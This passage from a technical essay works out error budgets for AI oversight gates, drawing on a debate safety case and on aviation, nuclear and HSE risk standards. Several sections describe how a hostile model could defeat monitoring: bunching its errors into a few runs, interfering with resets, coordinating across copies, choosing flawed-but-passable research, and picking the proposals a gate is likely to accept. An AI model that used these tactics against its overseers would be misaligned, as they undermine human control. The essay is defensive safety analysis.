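More training does not shrink *D*ε'*T*, because the same judge rewards the same errors in every round. The table applies the bound to the refund agent, with *D* = $100, *k* = 100, ε' = 1% and the unknown constant set to 1.

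| Decisions *T* | *Dk*√*T* | Per decision | *D*ε'*T* | Per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $10 million | $10 | $1 million | $1 |
| 100 million | $100 million | $1 | $100 million | $1 |
| 10 billion | $1 billion | $0.10 | $10 billion | $1 |

Beyond 100 million decisions, most of the possible loss comes from the constant error rate. The loss from this rate reaches $1 per refund only if every error costs the full $100, and a retailer that saves $5 by automating each refund could accept that. Whether a constant error rate is tolerable in a low-stakes setting therefore depends on how *D*ε' compares with the value of a typical decision.

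### The debate safety case

Buhl and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), use the low-stakes condition in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs is a sketch for a hypothetical agent that does AI research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by faking results. The company trains the agent through debate, and the argument rests on four claims:

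1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game close to optimally.
2. A system that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a share ε' of cases.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. With an error rate of ε, the system cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

The argument has gaps well before the fourth claim. A model might avoid certain strategies during training so that training never reinforces them, and Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to rule this out. They do not consider the argument strong with current techniques.

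The third claim also depends on the judge staying reliable. Commenting on UK AISI's forum version of the paper, one reader worried that debates could push the simulated human judges onto questions unlike those they normally handle, and that retraining would then pull the system towards the judges' mistakes. One suggestion in reply was to look for protocols that report uncertainty when the questions become too different from those people usually get right.

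To support the fourth claim, the company runs the agent in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send in a question, and the agent can use the machines as it likes for a fixed period. In 12 hours, for example, it might do one to two weeks of human work. It then sends back something like a research paper, and the developers reset the data centre. Debates evaluate every action, and developers use the paper only if it passes every one of several further debates. A separate copy of the system advises staff but cannot run code.

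The agent can then do harm only by escaping or through what leaves the data centre. In the case of a sabotaged paper, Buhl and colleagues argue that sabotage would take at least *Z* bad actions, because a false paper has to get through all those debates, and that an agent with error rate ε cannot take that many in one run. They do not give a value for *Z*. Because nobody knows where the judge fails, they assume that each error does as much damage as a highly competent adversary could do with it.

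### Ten bad actions in a thousand

Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, ε is 0.001 and *Z* is 10. The agent takes one bad action per run on average. If errors are independent, their number follows a binomial distribution, and the chance of ten or more is about 10⁻⁷. At two runs a day, the company could expect about one sabotaged paper every 13,000 years.

Nearly all of that safety comes from assuming that errors are independent. If we know only the average, the best general bound is Markov's inequality, under which a nonnegative count reaches *Z* with probability at most its mean divided by *Z*. Here the bound is 1/10, because if more than a tenth of runs had ten or more errors, those runs alone would push the average above one.

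An agent could reach this limit by behaving perfectly in nine runs out of ten and taking ten bad actions in the tenth. Its error rate would still be 0.001, but the company would receive about 73 sabotaged papers a year. An agent with the goal of sabotaging research would benefit from bunching its errors like this, because single errors scattered over many runs achieve nothing. The safety case assumes that every error is as damaging as possible, but to be cautious enough it must also assume the worst about when the errors happen.

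Errors can also cluster without any intent. Suppose the judge is unreliable on one research topic in ten, and the agent's error rate is 1% on those topics and zero on the others. The average error rate is still 0.001, and errors within a run are independent once the topic is fixed, but a randomly chosen run has about a 5% chance of containing ten or more errors.

Earlier mistakes can cause later ones too. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having models keep a running total over many turns, with wrong totals planted in the history. The more errors a model's past answers contained, the more it made later, and using a larger model did not reduce this effect. Models that reason before answering largely avoided the problem, so this cause matters less for current agents.

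The result also depends heavily on *Z*. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that continued training might give the agent actions that do more harm, so that fewer are needed for sabotage. In the table, the average stays at one bad action per run.

| Bad actions needed, *Z* | Chance per run if errors are independent | Limit if only the average is known |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00001% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 20% |
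| 3 | 8% | 33% |
| 1 | 63% | 100% |

An error rate of 0.001 is also far below what the theory currently offers. The safety case is written with prover-estimator debate in mind, and the earlier example for that protocol had an error rate of nearly 5%, which would permit almost 50 bad actions in a run of 1,000. The protocol's theorem limits only an average, so even a much lower rate would justify the Markov figure and not the binomial one.

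Resetting the data centre is meant to stop bad actions from accumulating across runs. If an agent could spread its sabotage over ten runs, it would take ten bad actions on average, and the chance of reaching *Z* = 10 would be 54% even if errors were independent. Buhl and colleagues note that an agent might interfere with the reset. Agents in different runs might also coordinate without communicating, because they are copies of the same system and may reach the same decision.

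Some sabotage might involve no bad actions. *Unexploitable search*, a post on follow-up work to the safety case, points out that tasks such as coding and research advice have many correct solutions, and that a misaligned system could exploit its freedom to choose among them. For example, an agent might always recommend a sound experiment but never one that would expose its flaws. Each recommendation would pass a debate about whether it is correct, and the count of bad actions would stay at zero.

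### When a single error is too many

In a high-stakes setting, *Z* is 1, so a falling average error rate gives little assurance. A system that makes √*T* errors in *T* decisions still makes 1,000 errors in a million decisions, and the first could be catastrophic.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) therefore sets a stricter target. In its model, an agent can act by itself or ask a mentor what to do, and the total risk of catastrophe it adds beyond the mentor's must approach zero as *T* grows. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes a version of this target for total irreversible damage.

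Plaut and colleagues assume that an action the mentor would take in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones. Even so, they prove that in the worst case an agent must either keep asking for help at a steady rate or face near-certain catastrophe. If the mentor's policy is simple enough for standard methods to learn, the agent can meet the target while asking less and less often. It still inherits the risk in the mentor's own decisions, so a fallible human supervisor limits how safe it can become.

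Buhl and colleagues accept that their third and fourth claims fail in high-stakes settings, but they see two ways to extend the argument. One is to apply debate and retraining to candidate actions before the system carries any out. They think this might make the third claim hold. They also think that generating many candidates would reduce the expected damage, but not enough to make the fourth claim hold completely.

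Screening removes only the errors that the debate can detect, and choosing among many candidates can make undetectable ones more common. Suppose 1% of candidates are harmful in a way that the debate misses, and these score higher than every honest candidate. A system that generates one candidate takes a harmful action 1% of the time. If it generates 50 and picks the highest-scoring one, the rate rises to 39%.

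The other possibility they raise is that people make fewer mistakes when the consequences are more severe, so the errors left after debate training would be minor. This is plausible for some errors, because a judge is more likely to notice a command that wipes a server than a rounding mistake. But one wrong character in a firewall rule can be disastrous and very hard to notice.

The limited evidence from coding agents does not support the hope. Anthropic's testers missed most of the planted commands, even though these were clearly dangerous. An earlier version of its classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger, such as a deletion, but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

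*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that shares three authors with the safety case, is more pessimistic. It argues that training on human approval concentrates a system's errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. The errors that remain are not necessarily mild.

Their argument is also a reason to doubt that research in an isolated data centre is low-stakes. In most sciences, later experiments expose earlier mistakes, but a mistake in research on whether the next AI system is safe could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each offer evidence that the next system is safe and all rely on the same assumption about how models behave. If that assumption is false, all ten can be misleading, and resetting the data centre between papers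 does not prevent this.

### What false rejections cost

An operator trades false acceptances against false rejections, because a system that avoids false acceptances by rejecting almost everything is useless. In the earlier version of Anthropic's classifier, a fast first stage blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower second stage re-examined whatever the first had blocked. Together, the two stages blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of dangerous ones.

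If 100 out of 100,000 actions are dangerous, the fast stage alone would block about 8,500 harmless actions and miss 7 dangerous ones, while both stages together would block 400 and miss 17. Adding the slow stage avoids about 780 false rejections for every extra dangerous action it lets through. If each false rejection wastes five seconds, the slow stage saves 65 minutes per extra miss, which is worthwhile if a typical miss takes half an hour to clean up but not if it destroys a database. The rates for dangerous actions come from only 52 examples, so the ratio is uncertain.

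How much a false rejection matters also depends on what happens next. At a false-rejection rate of 0.4% per action, a session of 500 actions has an 87% chance of at least one, assuming the errors are independent. If each one ended the session, the agent could rarely finish a long task. Anthropic instead has the agent look for a safer way to continue, so a false rejection usually means one retry. After three rejections in a row, or 20 in total, the system escalates to a person.

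People pay less attention when they are asked for approval too often, as happened with Anthropic's testers. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and 62% have at some point turned off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. A gate that raises too many false alarms can therefore let more harmful actions through. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that people pay attention when the questions are fewer and more meaningful.

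For some decisions, rejection is the more dangerous error. Blocking a call to the fire service could lead to deaths, while a false alarm wastes an hour of a fire crew's time. Delaying a security patch leaves a system open to attack. An operator who treats blocking as the safe default has to check that it won't delay anything urgent.

### Sorting decisions before setting a budget

The table sorts some typical decisions by how much harm a single error could do. The stakes depend on the setting, so a company with no working backup would have to move several of these decisions into a stricter class.

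| Decision | One false acceptance | One false rejection | Stakes and treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarding one answer in training | Later rewards outweigh it | Later rewards outweigh it | Low; limit the average error rate |
| Editing a file under version control | The user sees the change and restores the old version | One retry | Low; allow it and review later |
| Approving a refund of up to $100 | A loss of at most $100, which an audit can find | An annoyed customer | Low while *Dk* is small; cap the amount and audit often |
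| Accepting a research paper from an isolated run | Replication may expose it weeks later | A day's work lost | Low only if errors cannot build up across runs and no critical decision rests on the paper |
| Deleting rows from a live database | Staff notice quickly, but need a backup to recover | A short delay | High unless someone has tested the backup; otherwise ask a person |
| Publishing source code or passwords | Nobody can recall the copies | A short delay | High; block by default |
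| Calling the fire service | A wasted trip | Possible deaths | High for false rejections; allow it unless it is clearly a mistake |
| Deploying a new AI system after a safety assessment | Harm may come before anyone finds the error | Weeks of delay | High; retraining may come too late |

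## Setting the error budget

An error budget is the total probability or number of errors that an operator allows over a stated period, divided among decisions and causes. For low-stakes decisions it can be a count, such as 500 wrong refunds a month. For high-stakes decisions it has to be a probability, because the operator does not want the outcome to happen even once. The procedure starts from the outcome and works back to the verdicts:

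1. Name the unacceptable outcome, precisely enough that two people looking at the same incident would agree on whether it had happened.
2. Fix a period, and count the decisions in it that could lead to that outcome, including those made by every copy of the system.
3. Choose the highest total probability of the outcome that is tolerable over the period.
4. Divide that probability among the possible causes.
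5. Work out what share of harmful proposals each gate can accept without exceeding its part of the budget.

### A worked example

At a hypothetical company, AI agents make 10 million decisions a year. Of these, 100,000 are consequential, meaning a wrong one could do irreversible harm, such as destroying the only copy of a customer's records. (That is 1% of the total, close to the 0.8% of tool calls that appeared irreversible in Anthropic's count.) An oversight protocol checks every consequential decision before it takes effect. The company will tolerate a 1 in 1,000 chance of irreversible harm per year.

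Spread evenly over 100,000 decisions, this allows each one a probability of

0.001 / 100,000 = 10⁻⁸

of causing irreversible harm. By the union bound, a company that keeps every consequential decision within this limit keeps its total within 1 in 1,000, whether or not the errors are independent.

The 10⁻⁸ limit applies to the probability of harm per decision, and the gate can be wrong much more often. A decision does harm only if the agent proposes something harmful, the gate accepts it, and the accepted action causes the damage. Suppose 1 consequential proposal in 10,000 is harmful, and 1 accepted harmful proposal in 10 does irreversible harm. In the other 9, staff catch the action in time or it fails. If *p* is the gate's false acceptance rate, the probability of harm per decision is 1/10,000 × *p* × 1/10, or 10⁻⁵ × *p*. Setting this equal to 10⁻⁸ gives *p* = 10⁻³, so the gate may miss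 one harmful proposal in 1,000.

The same calculation is easier to follow with yearly totals. Let *B* be the budget for the year, *H* the number of harmful proposals that reach the gate, and *h* the chance that an accepted one does irreversible harm. Then

*p* ≤ *B* / (*H* × *h*).

Here *H* is 10 and *h* is 0.1, so *p* can be at most 0.001 / (10 × 0.1) = 0.001. The 10 million decisions affect this limit only through *H*. If the company doubles its use of agents and the share of harmful proposals stays the same, *H* doubles and the permitted error rate halves.

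Doubly-efficient debate has a soundness error of 2/5, so a gate that ran it once per decision could miss 400 times as many harmful proposals as this budget allows. At that rate, the gate would accept about four of the ten harmful proposals each year, and the company would have roughly a one in three annual chance of irreversible harm.

The tolerable total is a choice, and the same budget looks different to a company and to a regulator. For one company, a budget of 1 in 1,000 a year means about a 1% chance of irreversible harm over a decade. If 1,000 companies adopt that budget and use all of it, a regulator should expect about one case every year. Limiting each company's risk therefore does not limit the total across companies, and a developer that supplies a model to all of them might need a much stricter budget than any one customer.

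### Dividing the budget among causes

So far the whole budget has covered only the gate's errors. But irreversible harm can have other causes. Software might sort a consequential action as routine, so that it never reaches the gate, or the gate might crash and let everything through. The table gives each cause an illustrative share of the 0.001, using the same assumptions about how often proposals are harmful.

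| Cause | Share of the budget | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| The gate accepts a harmful proposal | 50% | A false acceptance rate of 1 in 2,000 |
| A consequential action skips the gate because of wrong sorting | 20% | About 20 such actions a year |
| The gate is off and nobody has noticed | 20% | About 1 hour 45 minutes a year |
| Causes that nobody has thought of | 10% | Nothing to calculate, since this is a reserve |

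The third row is surprisingly strict. If the gate silently stops working about once every 1,000 days and staff test it once a day, each failure will last about half a day before anyone notices. The gate will be off 0.05% of the time, more than twice the allowance. Testing it every nine hours would be enough to stay within the limit. A better solution is to block all consequential actions whenever the gate does not respond, so that a crash causes false rejections instead of harm.

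Moving budget from one cause to another makes sense when one of them is easier to reduce. If the company can make its sorting nearly perfect with a simple rule, such as sending every command that touches a live database to the gate, it can reassign most of sorting's 20% to the gate. The reserve is harder to justify, but without it the company is assuming that its list of causes is complete. The budget also needs room for causes that defeat several checks together, which the union bound covers only if the company has listed them.

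### Accidents and adversaries

The permitted rate of 1 in 1,000 depends on the assumption that only 1 proposal in 10,000 is harmful. If an adversary makes every consequential proposal harmful, *H* rises from 10 to 100,000 and the permitted false acceptance rate falls to 1 in 10 million. The false acceptance rate of a single run of the 2/5 protocol is four million times that.

| Harmful proposals a year, *H* | How this could happen | Highest false acceptance rate |
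|---|---|---|
| 10 | Accidents in 1 proposal in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1,000 | An attacker controls 1% of consequential proposals | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100,000 | An adversary controls all of them | 1 in 10 million |

These rows still assume that only one in ten accepted harmful proposals causes damage. A competent adversary would try to raise that share too. If every accepted harmful proposal succeeded, the figure in the last row would become one in 100 million.

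The accident rate is a reasonable basis for the error budget when an agent works from fixed templates on internal data, no outsider can influence what it reads, and long use has shown what sort of mistakes it makes. Even then the rate is uncertain. If auditors find 10 harmful proposals in a sample of 100,000, the true rate could easily be half or nearly twice what they measured, and they count only the kinds of harm they can recognise.

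It is a poor basis for an agent that reads incoming email or web pages, because anyone who can put text in front of the agent can try to make it propose something harmful, and can try again after each failure. It also fails if the model might be working against its operator, because all copies of a model share the same weights, so a hostile model could make harmful proposals wherever it runs.

A hostile model would probably not make every proposal harmful, because 100,000 harmful proposals would soon give it away. It would do better to wait for a few good opportunities and then pick the proposals that the gate is most likely to accept. The operator therefore needs a worst-case guarantee, which covers the false acceptance rate on those proposals, because an average-case guarantee covers only the average over all harmful ones.

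An operator who is unsure which situation applies can weight the two by their probability. With accidents alone, the expected number of irreversible harms per year is 10 × 0.1 × *p*, or *p*. With a fully hostile model it is 10,000*p*. If the operator thinks there is a 1% chance that its model is hostile, the weighted total is about 101*p*, and *p* can be at most about 1 in 100,000. The hostile case contributes nearly all of that total even though it is unlikely. The two cases contribute equally when the chance of hostility is about 1 in 10,000, so the operator can rely on the accident rate only if it can argue that the chance is well below that, which would be hard for a new model.

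Reducing the number of attempts can be easier than improving the gate. If the company suspends an agent whenever the gate blocks a proposal, and restarts it only after a person has investigated, an attacker usually gets one attempt before the investigation. Ten attacks a year then require no better a gate than ten accidents. The drawback is that false rejections also suspend agents. At the 0.4% false rejection rate of the earlier version of Anthropic's classifier, 100,000 consequential decisions would lead to about 400 suspensions a year, more than one a day.

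### How aviation arrived at one in a billion

Other industries have had to choose such numbers for decades. In commercial aviation, a failure that would cause many deaths may have an average probability of no more than about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. According to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which is guidance from the US aviation regulator, British officials worked out this figure when they certified Concorde, in three steps:

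1. They took the probability of a severe accident to be about one per million flight hours, or 10⁻⁶.
2. They estimated that the aircraft's systems caused roughly 10% of such accidents, which gave all systems together a limit of 10⁻⁷.
3. They assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each an equal share, or 10⁻⁹.

A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft, such as the loss of all hydraulic power, whatever combination of faults causes it. The officials took the third step because checking the total of 10⁻⁷ directly would have meant analysing every system on the aircraft together, which they considered impractical. With a fixed share, the team responsible for one system can check it without waiting for the others. But the total holds only if the assumed number of conditions is about right. An aircraft with 300 conditions, each just within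 its limit, would have three times the intended risk.

The permitted probability also depends on how bad the failure would be:

| Class | Effect on people | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Discomfort for passengers | About 10⁻³ |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 10⁻⁷ |
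| Catastrophic | Many deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ |

An operator of AI agents could grade decisions in the same way, with one limit for a wrong refund, a stricter one for a long outage and the strictest for irreversible harm.

The first step is harder to copy because aviation could derive a target from its accident record, whereas nobody has decades of data on AI agents with access to production systems. An operator could instead start from the human record, such as how often its own engineers have destroyed data beyond recovery, and require the agents to do better. This works only for harms that people have already caused often enough to estimate a rate.

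Aviation also requires more than a low calculated probability. Under the FAA's rules, no single failure may lead to a catastrophe unless officials agree that the failure is physically too implausible to happen, or it could be catastrophic only in extremely rare conditions. A calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen. The numbers apply only to hazards that engineers can control statistically, and the FAA does not treat them as goals for the accident rate. By this standard, a single gate in front of an irreversible action would be unacceptable however low its calculated error rate, because one wrong verdict would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

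The FAA does not consider it feasible to assign probabilities to mistakes by flight or maintenance crews. If a design depends on a pilot responding to a warning, the manufacturer has to show that the warning will appear, that the pilot will recognise it, and that the pilot can reasonably be expected to take the right action in time. Many AI deployments depend on a person who approves an agent's commands, and an operator could check the same three things before giving that person any share of the error budget. Anthropic's testers would have failed the check on recognition, because they missed most of the planted commands.

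### Safety integrity levels and limits on software

Many industries, including chemicals and rail, use IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, such as shutting down a reactor when the pressure gets too high. Engineers estimate how often the dangerous situation would arise without the function, then compare this with the tolerable frequency. The gap determines which of four safety integrity levels (SILs) the function needs.

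| Level | Probability of failure per demand, for functions needed at most once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, for functions needed more often |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A demand is an occasion when the function has to act. For the gate in the example, a demand is the arrival of a harmful proposal. This happens about ten times a year, so the right-hand column applies. If each irreversible harm counts as one dangerous failure, a budget of 1 in 1,000 a year is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which falls within SIL 2, a common target for industrial equipment. In the adversarial case, however, a false acceptance rate of 10⁻⁷ per demand is a hundred times lower than the bottom of the SIL 4 range, the strictest in the standard.

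Even if a system's calculated failure rate is low, the standard limits its level according to how carefully the manufacturer designed each device and how much redundancy the system has.

Regulators are especially cautious about software. *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), the UK Office for Nuclear Regulation's (ONR) guidance for its inspectors, gives 10⁻⁴ failures per demand as the best claim anyone can currently justify for a single computer-based safety system. Without a robust justification, inspectors should generally accept a claim of only about 3 × 10⁻¹, close to the 2/5 of a single debate. A nuclear inspector might therefore accept a gate that has to meet 10⁻³, given strong evidence about how its developers built and tested it. A requirement of 10⁻⁷ is a thousand times stricter than ONR's 10⁻⁴ limit. ONR leaves open the possibility that better engineering methods could justify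 lower figures in future.

Three weak classifiers in a row, each of which misses one harmful proposal in ten, may not achieve a combined miss rate of 10⁻³, because they could miss the same proposals. ONR warns its inspectors about a similar problem with low-integrity systems that each contribute a little to preventing the same accident. The claim for all of them together should be no better than about 1 in 10, partly because it is hard to tell whether their software could fail in the same way. Where the most important functions need two different safety systems and one is computer-based, ONR expects another that is not. A backup on disconnected storage plays a similar role for an AI agent, since no proposal that gets past the gate can delete it.

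### Tolerable risk, and reducing it further

A limit of this kind defines when an operator should stop, but not whether the operator should keep improving after meeting it. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001 by the UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), addresses both questions by dividing risks into three regions. Risks above an upper limit are unacceptable whatever their benefits, apart from exceptional cases. Risks below a lower limit are broadly acceptable, and regulators do not usually require further action. People may tolerate risks between the two limits for their benefits, provided the risks are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

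The suggested upper limits on an individual's risk of death are 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. The lower limit is 1 in a million a year for both groups. Most real risks are far below the upper limits. Even in construction, a notoriously dangerous industry, only about 1 worker in 21,000 died in an accident at work in 1999/2000. HSE says that these limits "rarely bite" and stresses that they are guidelines to interpret with common sense.

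HSE proposes a separate criterion that an accident killing 50 or more people at a single major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from a study of industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk to be only just tolerable after improvements. By this criterion, the example's budget of 1 in 1,000 would be five times too high if the irreversible harm could kill 50 people.

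For larger accidents, one published extension of the criterion lowers the permitted frequency in proportion to the number of deaths. It would allow an accident that kills 500 people once in 50,000 years, and one that kills 5,000 once in 500,000 years. HSE cautions that the original criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations, so these figures are at most a starting point for AI.

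In the middle region, an operator has to take a further safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a since-withdrawn document on major chemical hazards, turned this into two questions for operators: what more could they do, and why had they not done it? It mentioned 10 as a suggested upper value for the ratio of cost to benefit, with higher ratios for risks closer to the upper limit.

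Suppose irreversible harm would cost the company and its customers $20 million, and a second check would reduce its probability from 1 in 1,000 a year to 1 in 10,000. The expected benefit is 0.0009 × $20 million, or $18,000 a year. If the check cost $50,000 a year, it would fail a plain cost-benefit comparison. But if the company had to accept costs of up to 10 times the expected benefit, it would have to spend up to $180,000 a year to achieve this reduction, so it would have to buy the check even if it already met its error budget.

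HSE also expected operators to follow established good practice as a minimum, whatever their risk calculations showed. For AI agents, this would rule out arguments such as "our gate is so accurate that we no longer need backups". As of June 2025, HSE was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors but did not intend to change the framework's principles.

### Budgets that teams are supposed to spend

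Engineers who run large websites use the term "error budget" quite differently. If a team promises that 99.9% of requests will succeed over a month and the site receives 10 million, its budget is 10,000 failed requests. While some of the budget is left, the team can release new features and accept that a few will cause failures. When it runs out, the team stops releasing and works on reliability until the failure rate recovers. A team that never uses its budget is probably too cautious and could release faster.

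This works because a failed request does little harm and the user can try again, and because failures are frequent enough for the team to track each day how much of the budget it has used. Neither is true of irreversible harm. A year without a disaster does not justify riskier actions the next year, and it does not tell the company much about its risk. If the true probability were 10% a year, a hundred times the budget, nine years out of ten would still pass without harm, so showing that a gate meets such a budget takes other kinds of evidence.

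The web version does suit errors that people can correct, including most false rejections. The company might allow the gate to falsely reject 1% of harmless consequential proposals, or about 1,000 a year. If the gate currently falsely rejects 400 a year, the company can choose a stricter setting that falsely rejects up to 600 more but also catches more harmful proposals. It makes sense to use the whole budget, because each extra false rejection wastes only a little time, while the stricter setting gives some protection against irreversible harm. Proposals that are dangerous to block, such as urgent security patches, need a separate budget.

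### Numerical limits for AI

AI companies and lawmakers have mostly said how bad an outcome must be to count as catastrophic, but not how unlikely it should be. California's frontier AI law of September 2025 defines catastrophic risk partly by an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. It requires large developers to publish how they assess such risks, but sets no maximum probability. HSE's criterion for industrial sites uses the same number of people and attaches a frequency to it.

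The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework addresses harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. It ties safeguards to what a model can do, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. Google DeepMind's framework also uses capability levels. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, leaves signatories to define their own risk tiers and criteria for accepting a risk. The tiers must be measurable but can be based on capabilities, so a developer can comply without stating a probability of harm.

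Numerical limits do exist for performance on tests. xAI's framework of August 2025 let a model answer at most 1 in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with weapons, which is a false acceptance rate on a set of test requests. Turning this rate into a limit on risk also requires the number of such requests and the chance that an answer leads to harm, which correspond to *H* and *h* in the budget. The same ceiling would allow five answers a year if there were 100 dangerous requests, or 50,000 if there were a million.

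As published in 2025, none of these documents sets a ceiling on the yearly probability of a catastrophe. Developers revise their frameworks often, so an operator should check the current versions. In the debate safety case, Buhl and colleagues say that a real safety case should preferably state its claims as probabilities, but they list as an open challenge how to know what level of systematic error in human judgment is low enough.

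### Whether to set a number at all

The main argument for numerical limits is that without them nobody can tell when growth has made a system too dangerous. A gate that misses 1 in 1,000 harmful proposals has the same miss rate whether it receives ten a year or ten thousand, so only a limit on the total number missed shows when there are too many. Numbers also make disagreements specific, because two people who both call a risk "low" may differ by a factor of a thousand, and working through *B*, *H* and *h* shows them where they disagree. A fixed limit also protects people who bear the risk without sharing in the benefits, which a comparison of total costs and benefits does not.

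One argument against numerical limits is that they depend heavily on assumptions. In the example, the permitted false acceptance rate changed by a factor of 10,000 depending on who was assumed to be behind the proposals. A company that wants to deploy has an incentive to choose the favourable assumption, and the result will look just as precise. Aviation applies numerical limits only to statistically controllable hazards, and a model that looks for weaknesses in its gate is not such a hazard. A limit can also be so loose that it has no effect, or become a target that operators see no reason to improve on. But HSE notes that strict limits can push regulators towards worst-case scenarios that bear little resemblance to reality, at disproportionate cost.

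I think these objections count more against relying on a number alone than against having one. Aviation and the nuclear industry faced similar problems and kept their numerical targets, but added rules that don't depend on the estimates, such as the rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe. An AI operator can do the same. It can also publish the error rate it would permit if errors are accidental and the rate it would permit if they are adversarial, so that others can see how much the assumption matters.

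Irving has described a different way to choose a safety parameter, in a version of debate for human judges who are sometimes systematically wrong. Bob may overrule the human on up to a fraction ε of questions, so Alice can win only with an argument that would survive that many human errors. Here ε is the fraction of errors the protocol can withstand, whereas in the safety case it is the AI system's error rate. Raising ε makes the protocol safer but leaves fewer true claims that Alice can successfully defend.

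A reader asked how to choose ε when there are often no correct answers to compare the human ones with. Irving suggested having larger teams with more time and expertise recheck some of the questions, to estimate roughly how often ordinary judges go wrong. He also suggested setting ε based on competitiveness instead of safety. Developers would raise ε until the system stops making useful progress on its task, then lower it a little. He did not think this was a great option, but expected that developers would have to choose several safety parameters this way.

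The approach resembles ALARP in seeking as much safety as is practical for the operator, but it lacks ALARP's upper limit on risk. Suppose the system stops being useful when ε goes above 1%, while the judges are wrong on 3% of the questions that come up in debates. An operator tuning for competitiveness would choose 1% and deploy the system, although the protocol could not withstand its judges' actual error rate. With a limit set in advance, the operator would have to improve the judges, restrict the system to easier questions, or leave it switched off.

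## Lowering the error rate by repetition

Amplification can lower the false acceptance rate of doubly-efficient debate from 2/5 to the rates that the company in the budget example needs: 10⁻³ for accidents and 10⁻⁷ if an adversary controls every proposal. How much extra work this takes depends on the protocol and on the rule for combining verdicts.

We assume for now that runs on the same instance err independently, so a wrong verdict in one run doesn't make a wrong verdict in the next more likely. Runs that share a model or judge often don't err independently, and then the run counts below are too low.

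### Majority voting

Suppose each run is right with probability 1/2 + *g*, where *g* is the gap between the protocol and a coin flip. A protocol that is right with probability 3/5 has a gap of 0.1. Let *X* be the number of wrong verdicts in *n* runs, and count a tie as an error, so that the vote fails when *X* is at least *n*/2. The chance of failure has a simple upper bound:

1. Pick any number *t* above 1. *X* is at least *n*/2 exactly when *t*^*X* is at least *t*^(*n*/2). By Markov's inequality, the probability of this is at most the average of *t*^*X* divided by *t*^(*n*/2).
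2. A wrong verdict multiplies *t*^*X* by *t*, and a right one leaves it unchanged. If *w* = 1/2 − *g* is the chance of a wrong verdict, one run multiplies it by 1 − *w* + *wt* on average. Because the runs are independent, *n* runs multiply it by (1 − *w* + *wt*)^*n* on average.
3. The resulting bound is lowest at *t* = (1 − *w*)/*w*, where it equals (1 − 4*g*²)^(*n*/2).
4. Since 1 − *x* never exceeds *e*^(−*x*), this is at most *e*^(−2*ng*²).

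With a gap of 0.1, the bound is *e*^(−0.02*n*), which falls below 10⁻³ at 346 runs and below 10⁻⁷ at 806. Summing the exact binomial probabilities gives lower run counts, 235 and 663. The bound is convenient for planning, but an operator who pays for every run should use the exact values.

The second target is 10,000 times stricter than the first but requires fewer than three times as many runs. Each extra run multiplies the bound by about 0.98, so each further tenfold reduction takes about 115 more runs. The number of runs therefore grows only logarithmically as the target gets stricter.

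A small gap *g* requires many more runs. After *n* runs, right verdicts outnumber wrong ones by 2*gn* on average, while chance typically shifts this lead by about √*n*. The lead stands out only when *n* is many times larger than 1/*g*², so halving the gap quadruples the number of runs needed. The table uses the bound.

| Chance that one run is right | Gap *g* | Runs for 10⁻³ | Runs for 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
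| 9/10 | 0.4 | 22 | 51 |
| 2/3 | 0.167 | 125 | 291 |
| 3/5 | 0.1 | 346 | 806 |
| 0.55 | 0.05 | 1,382 | 3,224 |
| 0.51 | 0.01 | 34,539 | 80,591 |

Raising the success probability of a single run from 3/5 to 9/10 reduces the number of runs needed far more than relaxing the target error rate from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻³. At 663 runs for each of its 100,000 consequential decisions, the company would run about 66 million debates a year, more than human judges could handle. With the constants in the proof by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, settling one objection takes about 20 million human judgments, so even 235 debates could require nearly 5 billion judgments for a single decision.

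### Protocols that never reject a true claim

With the debate protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, the operator rejects a claim after a single loss instead of taking a majority vote. A false claim with sensitivity limit ρ and *d* levels therefore survives *k* runs with probability at most

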